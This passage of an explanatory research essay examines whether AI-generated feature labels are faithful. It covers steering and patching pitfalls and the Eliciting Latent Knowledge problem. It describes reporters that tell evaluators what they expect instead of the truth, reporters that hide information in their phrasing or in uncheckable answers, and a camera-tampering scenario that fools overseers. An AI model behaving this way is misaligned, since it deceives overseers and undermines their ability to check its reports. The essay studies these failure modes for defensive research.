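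In the Qwen model, turning *up* the disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers from 88% to 34% and replaced them with musings about contemplation. The standard check for broken text flagged none of these responses, although 84 of the 96 were heavily repetitive. The researchers therefore recommend also measuring word variety. They searched the model's 50 top-ranked features and found no other coherent switch of this kind, so a change of theme as clean as Gemma's may be uncommon.

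An intervention can also produce fluent output through the wrong mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's state outside its natural range, and constructed examples in which such a push activates a hidden pathway and still produces the predicted behavior. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Swapping in activations from real text probably reduces this risk, because the model has produced those values itself, though perhaps never in that combination.

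### When a correlated feature passes

A feature may also pass because its direction overlaps with the one the model really uses. Suppose the model decides to fill in a form by reading direction *u*, and the feature under test has direction *d*, at an angle θ to *u*. Steering by *c* along *d* moves the state along *u* by

$$c \cos\theta$$

If cos θ is 0.3, pushing the state by 10 along the feature's direction moves it by 3 along *u*, which may be enough to produce a form. The feature then appears to cause the behavior, although the model may never use the part of the feature perpendicular to *u*.

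Comparing the feature with random ones can show whether almost any intervention would have worked. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features at three intervention strengths on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew with each increase in strength in 51.8% of cases for features selected as likely causes of the model's answers and in 46.6% for random active features, so a steadily growing effect is poor evidence on its own. But random features seldom overlap much with *u*, so researchers should also test features that often fire on the same text.

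In a swap, researchers can vary the text that supplies the new activations, known as the *donor*. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses control donors to check whether an effect depends on the variable the donor is supposed to carry. In the Dallas example, features from a sentence about Houston should leave the answer as "Austin", because the state is the same. Features from a sentence about San Diego should produce "Sacramento", just as those from Oakland did. If the Houston swap also changed the answer, the features would probably carry information about the city, or the swap itself would be disrupting the model.

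Even a perfect result can fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". They tested two incompatible accounts of its intermediate steps and found 159 ways of mapping the accounts onto the network that passed every activation swap. It is unclear how common this problem is in large models, because nobody can list all the alternatives there. An intervention can also count against a label only if the label implies a different result. If researchers swapped activations only between one hospital form and another, the label "hospital admissions and patient records" could pass every time.

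## Whether training can favor the faithful explainer

Counterintuitive features and interventions can expose an explainer that says what people expect, but only after training. Developers would rather avoid producing one. The obvious method is to reward correct answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about why this may not be enough.

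The first theorem assumes an evaluator whose mistakes during training are regular enough for a model to learn. A model that always earns the highest possible reward must then reproduce those mistakes. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that do equally well in training, it may produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

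Developers can try to escape the second theorem by giving training such a preference. Most of the methods that Christiano and colleagues considered in 2021 add a penalty *R* to the ordinary loss *L*, so that training minimizes

$$L + \lambda R$$

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, *L* is the same for both and the one with the smaller *R* wins.

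Human mistakes raise the bar. If *F* is the faithful explainer and *E* the expectation-following one, training prefers *F* only when

$$\lambda (R_E - R_F) > L_F - L_E$$

Suppose *L* is the share of labels that the judges reject, and the judges are wrong about 100 of 1,000 features. The right-hand side is then 0.1, so the difference in penalties must exceed 0.1. A *λ* large enough to achieve this might also favor a crude explainer that gets many labels wrong but has a very small *R*.

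Christiano and colleagues designed their proposals for the vault example, as did the entrants in a 2022 contest who sent the Alignment Research Center 197 more. The rest of this section applies their ideas to feature labels. Except where it names a study, its claims are inferences from the published counterexamples, not experimental results.

### Penalizing complexity

A direct translator needs only a lookup from human concepts to the predictor's variables, so a penalty on complexity seems to favor it. This seems especially true if the reporter answers just one kind of question, such as how many people are in a room.

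As in the Game of Life, the counterexample is a predictor for which this lookup is longer than the human simulator. The translation needed to find the people is longer if the predictor reasons about atoms than if it reasons about rigid bodies. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

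The penalty has a further weakness for explainers because a language model can already predict what people would say, and limiting how much training changes the model doesn't remove that ability. Even with Pepper and colleagues' small adapter, the unchanged underlying model could still imitate an annotator.

However, the translation for a single feature may be very short. "Colon after a field name" is hardly more complex than "patient records", so the complexity penalty need not put a faithful explainer at a disadvantage there. It would do so for features with long, irregular rules, and people are also likely to misjudge those features.

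### Penalizing computation time

The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the whole video, even to answer one question. The direct translator may be able to look up a conclusion the predictor has already computed, which could save more computation as predictors do more processing.

But simulating a person takes little computation if the training questions require only easy inferences, and searching a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> variables might take more. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either, since an encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still consider this proposal more promising than the previous one, because they can't rule out a set of questions that would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

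A variant penalizes the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor usually works out earlier. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the robber may still take it. A reporter penalized for using later results can answer "safe" at that point.

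With labels, a time penalty could easily make training favor the explainer's first guess over a faithful explanation. The faithful explainer may need extra steps to notice that every mark on the admission forms falls on a colon, or to write a boat form and run it through the target model. The argument about reusing finished work applies better to an activation verbalizer, which receives the target model's state directly. But the verbalizer might recover the text from that state and guess from it just as quickly.

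### Demanding consistent answers

When two vaults are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter whose answers mention tampering only in that one looks suspicious. One prize-winning entry turned this into a requirement that answers change gradually. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the tenth attempt fits between two video frames. The human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there" on the tenth attempt, while the direct translator's answer hardly changes.

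To enforce this, researchers need a way to tell when two situations are close, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but can mean a large change in the world. An honest reporter would then be the one whose answers change sharply between similar states.

A bad reporter can also learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might still make honesty the easier policy.

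Simple checks have done poorly in practice. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of a language model when no correct answers for the task are available. One method trains a small classifier on the model's activations for a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". The classifier learns to give the two versions opposite, confident scores, which is meant to make it track truth.

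On a set of political claims, most methods tracked political leaning instead. Political leaning is an equally consistent distinction, since agreeing and disagreeing with a left-wing claim are also opposites. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions. They did not test more sophisticated kinds of consistency, so their results are evidence only against simple ones.

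An expectation-following explainer could give answers about the hospital feature that are consistent with each other but all false. It could say that the feature fires on prose about patients, does not fire on boat forms and would steer a travel diary toward doctors. Comparing similar features would not expose the mistake if the explainer took every layout feature for a topic feature. Requiring several explainers to agree would not expose it either if they shared the same expectation. Running one boat form through the target model would, because it would check the answers against the model's activity as well as against each other.

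### Rewarding answers that depend on the internal state

Unlike a human simulator, a direct translator can give different answers about two vaults that produce the same video, because the predictor's internal state differs. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to that state.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state only as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random choices. The reporter watches the video, works out which situations a person would consider possible, and uses the seed to pick one. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state, but they are no more reliable about where the diamond is.

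This counterexample applies to explainers almost unchanged. Suppose four features fire on admission forms, one each on colons, line breaks, dates and capital letters. An explainer rewarded for labels that vary with the vector could use the vector to assign each feature a different but wrong label from "patient details", "hospital wards", "medical history" and "next of kin". Such a reward would likewise lead the explainer to give different labels to the 101 features that share the label "plural nouns", whether or not the new labels were true.

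Measuring how much information the labels carry doesn't solve this. Even if the explainer could use only the four correct labels, there would be 4! = 24 ways to give each feature a different label, and only one of these assignments would be true. All 24 convey the same log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because someone who knew the assignment could identify the feature from its label.

Other entrants proposed making a second AI use the reporter's answers, most often to guess the predictor's activations. True answers would help the second AI, while a random seed might be too hard for it to decode. The Alignment Research Center thought this idea was better but found a counterexample to it too. The reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

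Natural language autoencoders train in much this way, since a reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the description. The private codes in Dingeto's artificial models and the implausible descriptions in Zhang and Turner's experiment partly support the counterexample. Testing descriptions on a separately trained reader, as Dingeto did, is a sensible precaution, but it would miss a false description that both readers interpret the same way.

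### When true answers are cheap

According to an objection posted on the Alignment Forum, a reporter could be useless even if training guaranteed that it never simulated anyone. Such a reporter would have a dictionary that links words to parts of the predictor, and it would answer by looking up what those parts contain. But a set of sentences usually has many interpretations under which all of them are true. If people's answers are the only feedback, any dictionary that makes those answers true will pass training, including one that links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs.

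The objection's author accepts that more questions would eliminate many accidental dictionaries. The greater worry is a reporter that builds its dictionary by choosing an interpretation that makes the expected answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. This reporter would technically be translating, but its answers would match a human simulator's. Where people were mistaken, a dictionary that made their mistake true would also score better than the right one.

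The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network contains enough structure for every such interpretation, or that training would find one, so this is only a possibility. Something similar can happen with labels. In the invented example where a simulator model took "patient records" to mean activity on colons, the label was false in ordinary English but true in the sense the explainer and simulator model shared.

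The author concludes that the original problem becomes either automating science, to find out whether the diamond is really in the vault, or automating interpretability, to find out what the predictor represents. The author recommends the second. A reporter would learn from experts who explain small parts of a network and then larger ones, and would also follow how each representation develops during training.

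The author admits that this reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors. For feature labels, the proposal therefore replaces ordinary raters with better-informed ones. That would probably help a lot with features like the hospital one, because an expert would test other forms. It would help less where experts share a mistaken theory.

### Answers that no person judged

The best reason for optimism is that researchers can measure what a feature does, whereas nobody can check whether invisible tampering took place in the vault. Each run of the target model supplies a correct answer that does not depend on human judgment, and the number of runs has no practical limit. Training on patching outcomes already uses such data.

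Friedl and colleagues distinguish observable variables from *latent* ones. In their example, the developers of a weather model have temperature readings but no record of sunshine, so they can check answers about temperature directly but can only infer the sunshine. A feature's activation is observable, like the temperature. A model that learned to predict the evaluator's verdict would be predicting a measurement, which is as reliable on a boat form as on an admission form. For questions about activations, the mistakes that both theorems rely on would not arise.

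Measured answers also defeat the random-seed explainer, at least if its labels have to predict activations. The label "next of kin" poorly predicts the activations of a feature that fires on line breaks, even if it identifies the feature's vector well.

The measurements still have to include texts for which the rival labels lead to different predictions. If one text in 10,000 is of this kind, a random sample of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. The larger sample is practical because the data are easy to collect, but no sample is large enough if the collection contains no such text.

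If training rewarded only predictions, an explainer could learn to predict activations almost perfectly and still write the label "patient records". To train the wording, developers need a reader that predicts activations from the label alone, which brings back the problem that the explainer and the simulator model may share assumptions. Varying the readers during training should help, as should writing labels as programs when the feature's rule can be expressed that way.

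Some claims about a feature's meaning may be impossible to test by any measurement. For example, the labels "field names on a form" and "places where the reader must supply an answer" could imply the same activations on every text and the same result from every intervention. More often, the labels differ on some test that nobody has run. If they never differ, no data can show which is right, and the explainer will presumably use whichever wording people find more natural.

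This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict when the feature fires. It matters more if the choice is between "the model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks artificial", because a reader of the first label may draw conclusions about the model's motives that no measurement supports.

### The Alignment Research Center's later approach

The Alignment Research Center has moved away from training penalties. In late 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed distinguishing cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it forecasts tampering that will make the diamond appear to stay. Its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) lists most of the 2021 approaches as ones it no longer pursues. By 2026, anomaly detection was mostly on hold too, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives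 one researcher's perspective.

The Alignment Research Center's current plan is to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behavior elsewhere, and build a better training loss from those predictions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

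These explanations are meant to improve a numerical estimate of what the network will do, and they need not be in words. This avoids rewarding an explanation for sounding right to a person, but anyone who wants to know in plain English what a feature stands for would still need a faithful explainer.
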